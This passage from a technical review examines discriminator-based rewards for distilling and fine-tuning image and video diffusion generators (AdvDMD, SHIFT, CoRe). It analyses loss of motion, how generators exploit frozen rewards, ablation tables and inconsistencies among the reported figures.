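| SD3.5, teacher | 40 | 84.55 | 0.69 |
| SD3.5, DMD2 | 4 | 82.38 | 0.66 |
| SD3.5, AdvDMD | 4 | 84.65 | 0.70 |
| SD3.5, DMD2 | 2 | 82.01 | 0.65 |
| SD3.5, AdvDMD | 2 | 84.11 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-Image, teacher | 50 | 88.32 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image, DMD | 2 | 84.08 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-Image, DMD2 | 2 | 87.92 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image, AdvDMD | 2 | 88.37 | 0.87 |

AdvDMD nearly matches or slightly beats its teachers on these benchmarks with a small fraction of the steps. It does less well on WISE, a test of world knowledge, where the 2-step Qwen-Image student scored 0.58 and its teacher 0.62. The GenEval scores for 4-step DMD2 are identical to those of another model, SD3.5-Turbo, in every category, which suggests a copying error.

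On Qwen-Image, most of the improvement came before GRPO was added. DMD2 scored 3.84 points above DMD on DPG-Bench, and AdvDMD added another 0.45. The 3.84-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator's gradient, because DMD2 also changes how often the fake model trains, and Wang and colleagues reran DMD2 but not DMD.

The ablations for 4-step SD3.5 give a closer look at the reward term.

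| Version | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|
| DMD2 | 82.38 |
| AdvDMD, discriminator reward, deterministic DMD samples | 83.85 |
| AdvDMD, discriminator reward, shared random samples | 84.06 |
| AdvDMD, with HPS and CLIPScore added to the reward | 84.65 |

The discriminator reward and its training schedule account for about 1.5 of the 2.3 points gained over DMD2. Shared random samples add 0.2, and the two extra reward models add 0.6. No run keeps the final reward but drops the rewards for intermediate steps, so their separate value is unknown.

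Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-step generator with Flow-GRPO and a frozen reward model, without distillation. With HPS as the reward, its score rose from the 40-step model's 0.282 to 0.324, but DeQA fell from 4.14 to 3.91 and the images became blurred. This is further evidence that a generator can exploit a reward even when training doesn't use the reward's gradient. Only the discriminator runs included distillation, so these results aren't a fair comparison between HPS and the discriminator as rewards.

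The LongCat derivation suggests another explanation for AdvDMD's gain over DMD2. If GRPO estimates the discriminator's gradient, AdvDMD follows that gradient twice, once by differentiation with a weight of 0.01 and once by random search. Some of the gain could then come just from giving the discriminator more influence. A DMD2 run with a larger weight on the gradient term would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

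## Discriminators that judge motion in video

The individual frames from a video generator can improve while its clips become almost still. The risk is greatest in image-to-video generation, where the generator receives the first frame and continues it. Repeating that frame with tiny changes gives a sharp, consistent clip with almost no motion. A discriminator that judges single frames can't detect the lack of motion, and one that scores whole clips, like GAN-RM's video classifier, may give motion little weight.

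### How a generator loses its motion

*Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to ordinary denoising training. At high noise levels, the noisy clip reveals almost nothing about its motion, so the network learns to rely on the clean first frame it is also given. When Zhao and colleagues added heavy noise to real clips and had existing models predict the clean versions in one step, the predicted clips had much less motion than the originals.

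Fine-tuning can further reduce motion. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), an open image-to-video model, in the standard way, its motion score fell from 16.64 to 9.60. The score is based on optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. Adding noise to the first frame during fine-tuning raised the score to 20.96 instead.

A low denoising loss is no evidence of good motion, because still clips are easier to denoise. In *TSD*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced every frame of some generated clips with the clip's average frame. The video model Wan2.1's denoising loss fell to between 27% and 61% of its original value, depending on the noise level.

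### Why annotators and FVD can miss it

Training on human labels can further reduce motion in generated video. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found that annotators often choose between a clean clip that barely moves and one with more motion but flicker or distorted limbs, and they tend to prefer the clean one. DPO on about 10,000 such choices lowered the generator's dynamic degree from 83.69 to 72.55 on prompts that describe human action.

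The solution was to make both clips from noisy copies of the same real video, so that they move alike, and to collect a label for each one-second segment. In over 60% of these pairs, each clip won at least one segment, which a single label per pair would not show. Dynamic degree stayed at 84.73, but annotating each pair took about three times as long.

Dynamic degree is a coarse measure because it records whether something moves but not whether the movement is plausible. According to *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025), the calculation takes the fastest 5% of the optical flow between frames and uses a threshold to label each interval dynamic or static. A clip with enough dynamic intervals counts as dynamic, and the score is the share of such clips. *VBench++* (2024) explains that VBench includes dynamic degree because a completely static video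 can do well on the benchmark's other measures of temporal quality.

FVD has the opposite weakness. It compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of features from real and generated clips:

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The features used to compute Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) normally come from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, point out that such a network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone. They made two sets of distorted real clips, one with the same distortion in every frame and one with a distortion that changed from frame to frame. Single frames were equally good in both sets, but the second set was visibly unstable. FVD was only 3.6% higher for the second set on face videos,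 and 14% to 36% higher on five other datasets.

They also froze generated clips by repeating the first frame. For one generator of time-lapse skies, this raised FVD from 157 to 231 (lower is better), so FVD is sensitive to missing motion. But when they selected the frozen clips that scored best from a larger pool, FVD fell to 116, below the score for the moving clips. Lowering the distance this way was much harder with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained without labels. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) suggests that this is because differences in appearance contribute more than flicker to the distance in the I3D features FVD normally uses, but less than flicker in VideoMAE-v2's.

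### SHIFT's short-term reward

SHIFT, a video method from Ye and colleagues, uses real clips instead of labels as supervision. Its two discriminators receive measurements of motion rather than the frames, which makes it harder for them to identify generated clips by texture or colour alone.

The short-term discriminator uses a basic assumption from optical flow, that a point on an object keeps its brightness as it moves. Let $I(h,w,t)$ be the brightness at row $h$ and column $w$ at time $t$, and let the point move at $u$ rows and $v$ columns per frame. Then

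$$I(h+u\,\Delta t,\; w+v\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t) = I(h,w,t)$$

For a small time step, subtracting the right side and dividing by $\Delta t$ gives

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + u\frac{\partial I}{\partial h} + v\frac{\partial I}{\partial w} = 0$$

The residual $\delta$ is the change in brightness that movement doesn't explain. Suppose brightness rises by 10 units per pixel toward the right, and the pattern moves right by 2 pixels per frame. A fixed pixel should then darken by 20 units per frame, which gives $\delta = -20 + 2\times10 = 0$. If the pixel darkens by only 5, the residual is 15, which could be flicker.

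Ye and colleagues start from an equation for fluids that also has a term for expansion. They drop that term because a fluid thins out as it expands, but an object doesn't get darker when the camera zooms in.

Ye and colleagues found that training the generator to minimize $\delta^2$ produced blurry, static clips, and the formula suggests why. In a still clip, the change in brightness and both velocities are zero, so the residual is zero. Blur also lowers the residual, because it shrinks every difference in brightness. Real clips have nonzero residuals, since lighting changes and cameras add noise.

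SHIFT trains a classifier to recognise residuals from real video. The network SEA-RAFT estimates the optical flow, and simple filters compute the changes in brightness. A vision transformer then receives the residual map and a map of how reliable the flow estimate is.

### SHIFT's long-term reward

Motion can look right from each frame to the next and still go wrong over a whole clip, as when a walking figure drifts back and forth without getting anywhere. To judge motion over the whole clip, the long-term discriminator uses a tracker, CoTracker3, to follow 1,024 points from the first frame. Its inputs are each point's displacement at every step, whether the point is visible, the tracker's confidence, and maps of how closely the points match their surroundings in nearby frames. The points are chosen at random for each clip, so the generator can't score well by moving only a few fixed places.

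Both discriminators first train on real clips and on four clips that the original generator makes from each real clip's first frame. Because the real and generated clips show the same subjects, the discriminators have to tell them apart by their motion. They keep training during fine-tuning, with one update for each generator update. The rewards are computed with a running average of the discriminators' weights so that the scores change gradually.

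### Combining rewarded clips with real ones

SHIFT's target $p^*(x)$ is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the discriminator's logit. Training tries to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is the same as maximising the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over samples from $p^*$. Nobody can draw those samples directly, so Ye and colleagues substitute a mixture of real and generated clips. They weight each generated clip by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the clip's reward minus the average reward of the generated clips. The mixture is a reasonable heuristic rather than an exact estimate.

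They then replace $-\log p_\theta$ with the denoising error and approximate $e^{A/\beta}$ by $1+A/\beta$. They drop the 1, because the real clips already supply ordinary training. This leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A}{\beta}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\tilde\epsilon\big\|^2 + \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $\tilde x$ is a generated clip, $x$ is a real one, and $\tilde\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ are the noise added to them.

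For example, suppose four generated clips have logits of −2, −4, −5 and −9. Their mean is −5, so the advantages are 3, 1, 0 and −4. With $\beta=100$, the setting in the main experiments, the weights are 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.04. Training makes the generator better at denoising the first two clips and worse at denoising the last. SHIFT limits advantages to between −10 and 10, so a generated clip has at most a tenth of the weight of a real one. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward remain small.

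The loss needs only finished clips, not the denoising steps that produced them, so SHIFT can use any sampler. It reuses each batch of generated clips ten times.

### Results on two generators

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned SVD on about 4,000 clips from DAVIS2017, and the larger Wan2.2 on videos of things melting, tearing and flowing. In the table, the appearance score averages six VBench measures, the motion score averages three others (smoothness, lack of flicker and dynamic degree), and the overall score averages all nine. Training time is per epoch, relative to supervised fine-tuning.

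| Generator and method | Appearance | Motion | Overall | Motion score | FVD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, untuned | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 4.39 | 395.87 | – |
| SVD, supervised | 85.07 | 76.09 | 82.08 | 2.69 | 322.81 | 1 |
| SVD, DenseDPO | 83.73 | 86.03 | 84.50 | 4.34 | 399.73 | 2.40 |
| SVD, Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 84.63 | 4.44 | 396.56 | 19.35 |
| SVD, SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 84.69 | 4.40 | 396.45 | 2.46 |
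| Wan2.2, untuned | 86.29 | 86.25 | 86.27 | 2.96 | 284.68 | – |
| Wan2.2, supervised | 87.14 | 83.34 | 85.87 | 1.94 | 151.44 | – |
| Wan2.2, SHIFT | 86.38 | 86.45 | 86.40 | 2.93 | 282.24 | – |

Supervised fine-tuning cut SVD's motion score by 39% and halved its dynamic degree, from 0.67 to 0.33, but it greatly improved FVD. This may be partly because FVD is biased toward appearance, but the supervised model was also trained directly on DAVIS2017 clips, and the SVD tests measured FVD against other clips from the same dataset. Track4Gen, which adds a point-tracking loss to supervised training, had the best FVD of the SVD models, 316.91, but a motion score of only 2.84.

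SHIFT avoided this loss of motion on both generators, and the difference is far too large to be noise. Its advantage over the untuned models, however, could be noise. On SVD the overall score rose by 0.28. Even if dynamic degree accounted for the whole gain in motion, it would have risen by only 2.4 points, or six clips out of 246, the number of test images in VBench's image-to-video set.

Other studies give a rough idea of how noisy such scores are. *Frozen by the Mean* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured dynamic degree on 72 clips per method, and the 95% interval for one of its gains ran from 4.3 to 23.2 points. Yang and colleagues trained each model three times, and the standard deviation of the overall VBench score was between 0.2 and 3.7 points. Those models changed more in training than SHIFT's did, so their scores probably varied more. But Ye and colleagues report neither repeated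 runs nor human ratings, and without them a gain of 0.28, or a lead of 0.06 over Flow-GRPO, is not good evidence of better videos. The saving in time is clearer, since an epoch of Flow-GRPO took about eight times as long.

Ye and colleagues also scored the Wan2.2 clips with VisionReward, a preference model that answers questions about a video. SHIFT scored 3.571 overall, almost the same as the untuned model's 3.566. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at 3.752, even though its clips had the least motion. It did 8.27 percentage points worse on the questions about motion, but its better appearance more than made up for this.

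The results also do not show how much SHIFT learned from the real clips. Real clips count at least ten times as much as any generated clip in the loss, yet SHIFT shows almost none of the gains in appearance and FVD that supervised training produced. Its updates may have been small, since it used a low learning rate and, on SVD, trained only small added weights in the layers that connect frames. A run with the same settings and every advantage set to zero would show how much of the preserved motion is due to the reward.

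Methods that need no training have produced much larger increases in motion. *Frozen by the Mean* strengthens the part of the prompt's guidance that varies between frames, which raised dynamic degree by 14 to 15 points on three generators. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) reduces attention from later frames to the first frame during early denoising. On a larger version of Wan2.2, this raised dynamic degree from 51.7 to 64.8, while video quality fell only from 58.0 to 57.7. Applying such a correction to a supervised model might restore its motion and keep its better appearance, which would make it a strong baseline for SHIFT.

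Yang and colleagues' work on few-step video generators provides firmer evidence for motion discriminators. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training iterations, the dynamic degree of their standard distilled model fell from 0.76 to 0.17. With an adversarial motion discriminator, it was still 0.58 at 3,000 iterations, and the difference between the two models was much larger than the variation among three runs. Their own method, which penalises low variation between frames and uses no discriminator, kept dynamic degree at 0.85.

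### The ablation, row by row

Ye and colleagues added SHIFT's parts to SVD one at a time and compared the versions after seven epochs.

| Version | Appearance | Motion | Overall | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| A0: short-term reward | 81.62 | 91.01 | 84.75 | 4.29 | 502.60 |
| A1: A0 with noise alignment | 82.53 | 87.18 | 84.08 | 3.75 | 472.20 |
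| A2: A1 with updated discriminator | 83.06 | 87.28 | 84.47 | 3.75 | 451.20 |
| A3: A1 with long-term reward | 82.48 | 89.31 | 84.76 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| A4: all parts | 83.63 | 86.98 | 84.75 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

A0 uses only the short-term reward, with a frozen discriminator. It has the highest VBench motion, but its appearance and FVD are the worst in the table, and its motion score is below the untuned model's. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking. Yet A0's overall score of 84.75 is higher than SHIFT's 84.69 in the main experiment, so a small rise in that score is not enough to tell a better generator from one that exploits its reward.

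A1 adds noise alignment, which gives the real and generated clips the same noise level in each training step. High noise mostly affects layout and motion, and low noise affects detail. If the levels differ, the reward can change the generator at high noise while the real clips correct it at low noise. Alignment recovers some appearance quality but lowers both measures of motion.

A1 and A2 differ only in whether the discriminator is updated. Updating it raises appearance from 82.53 to 83.06 and improves FVD from 472.20 to 451.20, while the motion score doesn't change. This reverses nearly half of the drop in appearance from the untuned model and a little over a quarter of the rise in FVD.

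A3 adds the long-term reward to A1 and keeps the discriminators frozen. Dynamic degree rises from 68.54 to 75.93 and the motion score from 3.75 to 4.14. A4 also updates the discriminators, which recovers nearly all of the lost appearance quality and reverses about 90% of the worsening in FVD. VBench motion falls by 2.33 points, although the motion score rises.

The benefit of updating the discriminators is clearer with longer training. By the ninth epoch, A3's overall score had fallen from 84.76 to 81.90, while its reward kept rising, from −5.15 to −2.22 over the run. A4's overall score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. This is good evidence that updating the discriminators prevents a collapse, though it comes from one run of each version.

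The benefit may be smaller at the setting used for the main results. In separate runs of the A1 version, FVD after nine epochs was 570 with $\beta=1$, 493 with $\beta=10$ and 414 with $\beta=100$. A1's FVD of 472 after seven epochs is closest to the $\beta=10$ run, which suggests that the ablation used a stronger reward than the main experiments. A weaker reward pushes the generator less toward exploiting a frozen discriminator.

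When Ye and colleagues used a smaller convolutional network, ResNet-34, as the discriminator instead of the vision transformer in A0, VBench motion rose to 94.72, but appearance fell to 77.27 and FVD rose to 636.2. They think the generator exploited the network's focus on small regions by adding texture artefacts. The two networks also differ fourfold in size, so the comparison doesn't establish whether architecture caused these changes.

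Ye and colleagues say that using the sigmoid probability instead of the logit as the reward effectively stalled training, but they give no scores for that run. The arithmetic supports their claim, since logits of −4 and −6 differ by 2, while the corresponding probabilities, 0.018 and 0.002, differ by less than 0.02. A3's average reward started in roughly this range. Because SHIFT doesn't rescale such small gaps, the sigmoid leaves it with almost no reward signal.

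## Reward hacking and instability when generator and discriminator train together

SHIFT's sigmoid reward stalled training because the scores differed too little to provide a signal. Its frozen discriminators provided a misleading signal, giving higher and higher rewards to videos that were getting worse. A remedy for one problem can aggravate the other, so this section treats five failures separately.

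| Failure | What happens | Evidence from fine-tuning modern generators |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the trained region | The generator makes outputs unlike those the discriminator learned to judge, and some get undeserved high scores | Measurements with frozen rewards |
| Irrelevant cues | The discriminator relies on something viewers don't care about, such as compression | Indirect for image statistics, none for compression |
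| Saturated or bunched scores | Different outputs get nearly equal scores | Measurements with frozen video rewards, and a stalled SHIFT run without published figures |
| Loss of diversity | Outputs become alike | Measurements with frozen rewards |
| Cycling | Each model keeps undoing the other's changes, and neither settles | None, an inference from older adversarial networks |

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from fine-tuning a video generator with frozen and updated rewards. How the scores are calculated affects every method, so this section covers that first.

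### Saturation and normalisation

A saturated sigmoid nearly stops SHIFT's updates but only distorts GRPO's. Suppose three images have logits of 4, 5 and 6. The sigmoid turns these into rewards of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which shrinks the gaps from 1 to 0.011 and 0.004. SHIFT subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the centred rewards would be −0.009, 0.002 and 0.007, compared with −1, 0 and 1 from the logits. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from the logits.

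GRPO also loses the signal when the differences between scores are too small for the number format to represent. Adv-GRPO trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so sigmoid scores for logits of 7 and 8 would both round to exactly 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation also creates illusory advantages when scores are close because the images are equally good. Suppose four images score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. The standard deviation is 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If each score also had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002, only about a quarter of the variance in the scores would come from the images, but the updates would still be full-sized.

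In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues show that the gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences in reward are amplified when $\sigma_r$ is small. They argue that this amplification causes reward hacking, and that clipping the advantages would only make the updates smaller. But random errors make training wander and mostly cancel out over many groups, while a consistent bias accumulates. When they used the scorer UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark, which suggests that dividing by $\sigma_r$ amplified a small bias in favour of dark images.

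Scores can also bunch together during a training run, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* with two frozen scorers, VideoAlign and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. To counter this, they give less weight to any part of the reward whose scores no longer separate the videos in a group.

When the discriminator is updated during training, closely bunched scores can be a sign that the generator matches the references. Standard GRPO would then turn the remaining noise in the scores into full-sized updates and keep changing the generator even though it no longer needs to improve.

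### Irrelevant cues, lost variety and cycling

Compression is a simple example of an irrelevant cue. Suppose the references are JPEG files from the web, while the generator's images reach the discriminator uncompressed. JPEG compresses images in 8 × 8 pixel blocks, which can leave a faint grid. The discriminator could classify most images by this grid alone, and the generator could raise its reward by drawing one. Developers can test for this by compressing some generated images and scoring them again. If the scores rise sharply, the discriminator is using compression as a cue. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the references and generated images the same resolution, file format and encoding.

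Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a discriminator from scratch and found that it was accurate but worked badly as a reward. This is the closest evidence for this kind of failure, but it doesn't show which cue the discriminator relied on.

Loss of diversity is well documented in generators trained with preference models as the reward. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes DiverseGRPO, which sorts the images for a prompt into clusters of similar content and gives each image a bonus inversely proportional to its cluster's size. This raised a diversity score by 13% to 18% without lowering quality. In theory, a discriminator that trains alongside the generator needs no such bonus, because it lowers the score of anything the generator makes too often. The Adv-GRPO and CoRe experiments don't measure whether this happens in practice.

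Cycling is the least certain of the five. It happens in older adversarial networks and in simple models like the earlier two-number example. Establishing it here would require seeing a generator return to a kind of output it had abandoned. CoRe's published scores include a rise followed by a collapse, but no return.

### CoRe's frozen reward

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a fairly small text-to-video model. Their reward model scores noisy latents without decoding them into video. It takes features from the eighth block of the generator's network, and a small head combines them into one vector and turns it into a logit.

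In tests of four blocks, features from block 8 predicted 76.4% of held-out preferences correctly. Training with block 8 lasted 850 generator updates before dynamic degree fell below 30, compared with 290 for block 16.

CoRe backpropagates the reward's gradient through the last denoising step, whereas GRPO uses only the reward score. In CoRe, the gradient's path is short, the reward is computed from the latent without a decoder, and every update to the generator also changes the head's input features. Su and colleagues argue that these conditions let the generator exploit the reward unusually fast, so exploitation may not be as fast under GRPO as in their experiments.

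With a frozen reward and no other training loss, the score approached 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos blurred by update 15, developed grid-like patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100. Adding ordinary flow-matching training on the reference clips slowed the decline. The table shows one such run. "Spread" is the typical distance between neighbouring generated clips in the reward model's feature space, divided by the same distance for reference clips.

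| Measure | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Average score of generated clips | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Average score of reference clips | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Spread | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with motion, fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Su and colleagues measured it on 72 videos, so the number with motion fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because a subject that doesn't move hardly changes between frames.

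The smaller spread is evidence of lost variety, at least in the features the reward uses. In a larger sample from a frozen-reward run, only 1.3% of the clips' nearest neighbours in this feature space came from the other collection. The generated clips formed a separate group with uniformly high scores.

Some of the gap existed before fine-tuning, since the untuned generator's clips already scored 0.666, compared with 0.551 for the references. Adv-GRPO's trigger rule would have flagged that initial gap as possible reward hacking before training began. The stronger evidence of reward hacking is that the gap doubled while motion collapsed.

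### Updating the reward without anchors

Su and colleagues then retrained the head as the generator changed. In their first runs, they trained the generator toward a fixed score and used no loss to keep its features close to those of the references. The average covers six VBench measures.

| Generator learning rate | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
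| Untuned | – | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 | 82.67 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 | 82.01 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 96.32 | 81.02 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 | 71.88 |

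Motion first increased, then collapsed to 19.44% and 16.67%, or 14 and 12 moving videos out of 72. The higher learning rate made the collapse happen earlier. Retraining the reward is therefore not enough to keep joint training stable. Updating the discriminators did prevent a late collapse in SHIFT, but SHIFT gave real clips at least ten times the weight of any generated clip.

The average mostly reflects motion. Between steps 300 and 750 of the slower run, the average fell by 10.2 points. The fall in dynamic degree alone would have lowered it by 11.7 points, but small gains in other metrics offset 1.5 points of that.

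### How the complete CoRe method works

The complete method trains the head on three kinds of clip: a preferred reference $x^+$, a rejected reference $x^-$ and a generated clip $\hat x$. With $\ell$ as the logit, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. If the preferred reference has a logit of 0.5, the rejected reference 0.1 and the generated clip 0.2, the loss is $0.55 + 0.5\times0.51 = 0.81$.

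The first term trains the head to separate references from generated clips. On its own, it could reward resemblance to any reference, including bad ones. The second term trains the head to rank good references above poor ones, and it remains useful when generated clips are hard to distinguish from references. The loss never compares generated clips with rejected references, so it doesn't directly determine which should score higher.

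The generator has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \max\big(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x)-\delta\big) + \lambda_k\Big(1-e^{-\|z(\hat x)-z(x^+)\|^2/2s^2}\Big) + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}$$

The first term is the relative target. With $\delta=0$, it stops affecting the generator once the generated clip scores as high as the reference for the same prompt. The second term is the feature anchor, which pulls the generated clip's features $z(\hat x)$ toward the reference's. The constant $s$ sets how quickly this pull weakens with distance, and $\lambda_k$ sets the anchor's weight. The third term is ordinary flow-matching training on the references.

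The head gets ten updates for every generator update, each with newly generated clips. This keeps its scores current, and the extra updates take fairly little compute because they change only the small head.

Su and colleagues evaluate a running average of the generator's weights instead of the latest weights. Each update keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the new weights, so after 100 updates the starting weights still make up 37% of the average ($0.99^{100}$). Averaging smooths out fluctuations, but it also makes the evaluated model lag behind the latest weights.

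### What the ablations support

The runs in the main comparison share a warm start, in which the head trains for 200 steps, then the generator for 100 with a fixed target, then the head for another 100. The runs then continue with different generator losses. All values except those in the last row come from the appendix.

| Generator loss | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
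|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 500 | 56.94 | 64.09 | 96.74 |
| Relative target | 500 | 69.44 | 65.85 | 95.88 |
| Relative target and anchor, $\lambda_k=0.05$ | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 |
| Relative target and anchor, $\lambda_k=0.03$ | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| CoRe, as in the main table | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

The relative target kept nine more videos moving than the fixed one. Su and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the head scoring both references and generated clips near 0.55, so the generator could never reach the fixed target of 0.9 and the reward pushed it at every step. The relative target was already met on 44% of steps, and the average reward loss fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

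The anchor runs had 9 to 11 more moving videos than the relative target alone, but the anchor may not have caused the whole difference. The anchor results come from step 600 and the others from step 500, so the anchor runs may have trained for longer. Reducing the anchor's weight also didn't reduce motion. Su and colleagues used one fixed seed, and differences of this size on 72 videos are uncertain.

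The test of averaging used two other runs, which had a fixed target and different training pairs, chosen for motion. At step 400, dynamic degree was 47.22 without averaging and 58.33 with it. Both runs were still losing motion, so averaging only delayed the decline. No ablation isolates the three-way loss or the ten-to-one update ratio, so their separate effects are unknown.

The extra motion comes with lower subject consistency, which fell from 96.35 to 92.89 in the main table. Su and colleagues report that the number of moving videos rose from 50 to about 60, while consistency within moving videos fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Still videos stayed at 0.98. If only the number of moving videos had changed, average consistency would have fallen by about 0.4 points. The fall calculated from the reported figures is about 4.6 points, so nearly all of the loss comes from subjects changing more within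 each moving video. The automatic score can't distinguish a harmless effect of larger movements from subjects losing their shape.

On the full VBench benchmark, CoRe scored 84.92, compared with 83.96 for the untuned model and 84.78 for SIPO, a preference-optimisation method. Its VBench-2.0 total rose from 56.3 to 58.03, with the largest gain in controllability, from 33.8 to 38.29. Training took about two hours on four H100 graphics cards. Supervising the reward at two noise levels instead of one raised the VBench score to 85.17 but took 2.3 times as long.

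### The references are not real videos

CoRe takes its reference videos from VideoDPO's preference pairs, which are generated clips, although Su and colleagues describe them as real videos. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the generator they wanted to tune to make four clips for each of 10,000 prompts, ranked the clips with an automatic score, and paired the best with the worst. CoRe's "negative reals" are therefore the lowest-scoring generated clips rather than real videos labeled as having poor motion.

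VideoDPO's ranking score combines smoothness, flicker, subject consistency, imaging quality, aesthetic quality, dynamic degree and agreement with the text. Its design follows VBench, which is also CoRe's main test, so some of CoRe's gain may come from learning what VBench's scorers reward. The ranking also depends indirectly on human ratings, because one of its scorers is the LAION aesthetic predictor.

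The references may also be worse than the generator's own videos. The three generators in the VideoDPO experiments had dynamic degrees between 27.78 and 42.50 before tuning, well below Wan2.1's 68.06. This could explain why Wan2.1's clips outscored the references from the start. It could also explain part of the collapse into stillness, since an updated discriminator should reward stillness if the references move less. It can't be the whole explanation, because motion also fell in the runs with motion-based pairs.

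CoRe's increase in motion is harder to explain because its references are generated. Su and colleagues attribute the increase to the anchor, which they think makes the generator copy the movement in the matching reference clip. But copying clips from generators that produce less motion should reduce motion, unless the selected clips had an unusually large amount of it.

Imaging quality also fell on still videos, from 70.4 to 66.2. Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator copying the image statistics of its 480p training clips. This is the closest CoRe comes to measuring reliance on an irrelevant cue, though the experiment didn't test resolution separately.

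### CoRe's tables disagree

The main table lists a dynamic degree of 86.72 for CoRe, while the two versions in the appendix have 81.9 and 84.7. With 72 videos, dynamic degree can change only in steps of 1.39 points. The appendix values correspond to 59 and 61 moving videos, but 86.72 falls between the values for 62 and 63. The peaks of 83.72 and 89.67 without anchors don't correspond to whole numbers of videos either, though the collapsed values do.

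The main table and appendix also differ on other measures. Aesthetic quality is 64.47 in the main table but 59.4 and 58.7 in the appendix. The six-measure average is 84.05 in the main table but about 81.0 and 81.4 in the appendix. The untuned model averages 81.38, so by the appendix figures CoRe gains motion but loses some quality and consistency, and the average does not improve. The subject-consistency calculation above also implies about 91.3, which fits the appendix better than the main table's 92.89.

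The frozen-reward results are inconsistent as well. At step 500, dynamic degree is 54.17 in one table, 67.06 in another and 68.1 in the appendix. These may come from different runs, but that would mean not every run with a frozen reward had lost motion by that step. Another plot shows no clear rise in the reward over 2,500 updates with flow-matching training, unlike the rise from 0.636 to 0.742.

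CoRe's long-term stability is also uncertain. The slower run without anchors trained only the head for its first 200 steps, so it had made 550 generator updates when its collapse was recorded at step 750. According to the appendix's training schedule, CoRe had made at most about 300 updates by step 600. The experiment supports the relative target over the fixed one at equal training length, but it doesn't show that CoRe would remain stable as long as the run that collapsed.

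### Comparing the stabilising measures

| Measure | Evidence | Cost or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the discriminator | Prevented a late collapse in SHIFT, but not in CoRe's runs without anchors | The reward has no fixed scale |
| Training on reference data as well | Greatly slowed the collapse under CoRe's frozen reward | The generator also learns the references' faults |
| Relative target | Nine more moving videos out of 72 than with a fixed target | One run |
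| Feature anchor | 9 to 11 more moving videos | Lower subject consistency, possibly longer training |
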